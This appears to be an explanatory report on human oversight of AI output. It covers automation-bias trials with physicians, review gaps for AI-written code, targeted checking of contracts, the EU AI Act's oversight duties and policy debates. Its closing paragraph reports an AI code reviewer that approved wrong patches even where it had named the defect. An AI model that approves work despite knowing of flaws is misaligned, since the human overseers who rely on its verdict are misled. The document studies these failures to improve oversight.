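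Advice from a model can also waste a programmer's time. In the debugging experiment in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without a language model solved more tasks correctly than those with one. Some who had a model kept following advice that could not lead to a solution.

Programmers do reject wrong advice. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examined how developers responded to review comments from AI agents and found 63 discussions in which they dismissed a comment as factually wrong or a false alarm. In another discussion, classified separately as a hallucination, an agent warned that a change had removed required Java setup steps, and the developer replied that those steps had never existed. But these cases include only errors that somebody noticed, so they do not show how many wrong comments developers accepted.

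### Doctors who received wrong advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors against wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

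| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score (%) | 84.9 | 73.3 | −14.0 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct (%) | 90.5 | 76.1 | −18.3 |

The scores cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points.

Some of that fall may have come from missing out on correct advice rather than from being misled. The trial had no group without AI, so it compared physicians who had flawed advice with colleagues who had correct advice on the same cases. The averages also do not show how often a physician followed a particular error.

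Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, though they did not randomise the physicians. Forty-six dermatology physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a system built on Llama 4 Scout that cites medical sources, and could change their own. They also judged whether each citation supported CORA's answer.

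| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 31 of 48 (65%) |

The physicians gave up a right answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong, and in nearly two thirds of those where a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer. The second figure is imprecise because it is based on only 23 cases. The citations may not have caused the change of mind, since a physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support in the source.

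A model that makes a familiar-pattern error could easily find a source that seems to support its answer. If it misreads "if" in a contract as the standard "unless", a textbook on standard carrier clauses will appear to confirm the misreading. The reviewer would need to look at the clause in the contract itself.

CORA raised the physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better on average by accepting every answer it gave. They kept a right answer 31 times when CORA was wrong. However, they rejected a correct answer from CORA 61 times, and 6 times they changed a right answer to a wrong one although CORA was right.

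This result comes from ordinary exam questions, some of which Llama 4 may have seen in training. Review can help more where the model does badly, as on the altered riddles. But it can lower accuracy when the model is usually right and the reviewer often rejects correct answers, and counting the errors that reviewers catch will not show that drop.

Experienced reviewers are less likely to accept a wrong suggestion, but they still often do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The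 suggestions did not come from a language model or any other real system, and 12 of the last 40 were wrong, which may be more than a hospital would tolerate.

Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment were indistinguishable from those of doctors who had not. The researchers take this as evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot's content. But an overall comparison of notes provides little evidence about the few cases in which a chatbot is wrong.

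### More code than people can review

Even careful reviewers can't catch errors in work they don't have time to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before it is added.

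The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. The effect is easier to see for every 100 pull requests at the start:

| | Start | April 2026 |
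|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89 | about 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | about 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | about 99 |

People therefore reviewed more changes than before, but nine times as many changes went through without human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely and found nothing to say.

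He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. Neither measure counts faults that nobody has found yet. "Goto fail" went unnoticed for 17 months, and the study ended ten months after the company set its goal. The company also had unusually generous AI budgets, so other companies may not see the same growth.

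*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have AI projects. Throughout the study, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so it may depend more on who submits the code than on whether AI wrote it.

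Review is rarer in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Colleagues may have read some of this code without leaving a record.

### Choosing which documents to check

When there is too much to review, the choice of what to check can matter more than the skill of the reviewer. Suppose a company has a model read 10,000 delivery contracts and record who pays for damage in transit. In 100 of them, someone has altered the standard clause, for example from "unless" to "if", and the model misreads 40 of those. A reviewer who looks at a misread contract catches the error 75% of the time. The expected number of errors caught is then:

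errors caught = misread contracts among those checked × 0.75

The company can afford to have people check 500 contracts. A random sample of 500 will contain an average of 2 misread contracts. The company can instead have software compare every contract with the standard text. Suppose the software flags 500 contracts, including all 100 altered ones and 400 with harmless differences.

| What people check | Contracts read | Misread contracts among them | Errors caught on average |
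|---|---|---|---|
| A random 5% | 500 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Contracts flagged by the comparison | 500 | 40 | 30 |
| Every contract | 10,000 | 40 | 30 |

For the same effort, the comparison catches 20 times as many errors as the random check. It catches as many as reading everything, with a twentieth of the work. The random check has about a 22% chance of catching no errors, which could lead the company to think the model makes none.

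The numbers are invented, and the 75% may be too high. If reviewers only matched the 49% accuracy of the programmers who judged incorrect assertions, they would catch about 20 errors in the flagged contracts and 1 in the random sample. They might do worse in the random sample, where 498 of 500 answers need no correction and their attention is likely to wander. Even if reviewers caught 75% of the errors, 10 misread contracts would remain.

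The comparison also depends on a standard text, so it cannot flag a contract that the other party drafted from scratch. It also cannot flag an error that the model makes with an unaltered clause. Reviewing a small random sample of the unflagged contracts is therefore still worthwhile. It will catch few errors, but it can reveal a kind that the company did not expect.

### Rules that require human oversight

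Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the law calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
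- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely.

For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

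These duties do not apply yet. The original law set August 2026 as the starting date for many high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An ordinary coding assistant or a tool that summarises contracts will usually fall outside Article 14.

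The article does not specify how many errors a reviewer has to catch. The physicians in Pakistan had taken a course on evaluating AI output and still did worse with flawed advice, so being aware of automation bias is not enough to prevent it.

The *Financial Times* reported in March 2026 that, after a series of outages, an Amazon executive told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes. Such a rule gives each change an experienced reader but concentrates the work on fewer people. The company that He and colleagues studied instead began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review.

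In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of a human check can make a flawed system seem acceptable, and that it shifts the blame for errors from those who chose the system to the employee who was supposed to catch them. Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

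Others accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), agrees that overseers are unreliable and suggests designing institutions on the assumption that they will fail, with safeguards such as making decisions collectively and holding overseers to account. Sterz, Baum and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), argue that for oversight to work, the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions.

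These replies do not contradict Green's main demand for evidence that a given form of oversight works. In the contract example, a company could gather such evidence by putting known errors among the outputs and counting how many its reviewers catch and how many right answers they reject. If the reviewers let through 10 misread contracts and the company cannot accept even one, hiring them has not made the model suitable for the task.

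### When to review and what to show the reviewer

Human review before acting is easiest to justify when the action is hard to undo or an error is likely to stay hidden. A change to signature-verification code needs review before release because users would not notice a missing check. A clinician should review an AI-written note before signing it, since the next doctor may rely on a false "no known allergies". The seller's insurer should read the altered clause before rejecting a claim.

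Checking a model's output after it has been used is enough when errors do little harm, are easy to correct and are likely to be noticed. If a model sorts old contracts into folders, an employee who finds one in the wrong place can move it. Someone who follows a model's advice to walk to the car wash will notice on arrival that the car is still at home. Reviewing a sample of such outputs later can still show whether the error rate is rising.

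The reviewer's task should be as narrow as possible. In Meta's study of code changes, engineers answered fastest when they saw how the program's behaviour had changed, without the test code. The same idea can be applied to other work:

| Task | What the reviewer should see |
|---|---|
| A contract with an altered clause | The standard and actual wording side by side, and who pays in one concrete case |
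| A changed program | An input for which the old and new versions give different results, and what the programmer intended |
| A suggested diagnosis | The findings that count against it, after the doctor has recorded a first diagnosis |
| An AI-written clinical note | The part of the conversation behind each statement that a symptom is absent |

Recording a first answer keeps the reviewer's judgement separate from the model's at the start, but the model's answer can still influence it later. This happened with the physicians who saw CORA's answers, even though they had all recorded their own first.

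Warnings about individual cases can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case, based on the judgements of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

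The test suited the traffic light well because the researchers had inserted the errors, so the other models had no particular reason to make the same ones. If several models have learned the same usual answer, they may all approve a familiar-pattern error, and the reviewer will see a green light. A comparison with the original text or program does not have this weakness.

A human reviewer should also see an automated checker's comments, not only its verdict. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. At its high effort setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 of them, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. A programmer who saw only the approval would have had no reason to look for the defect.
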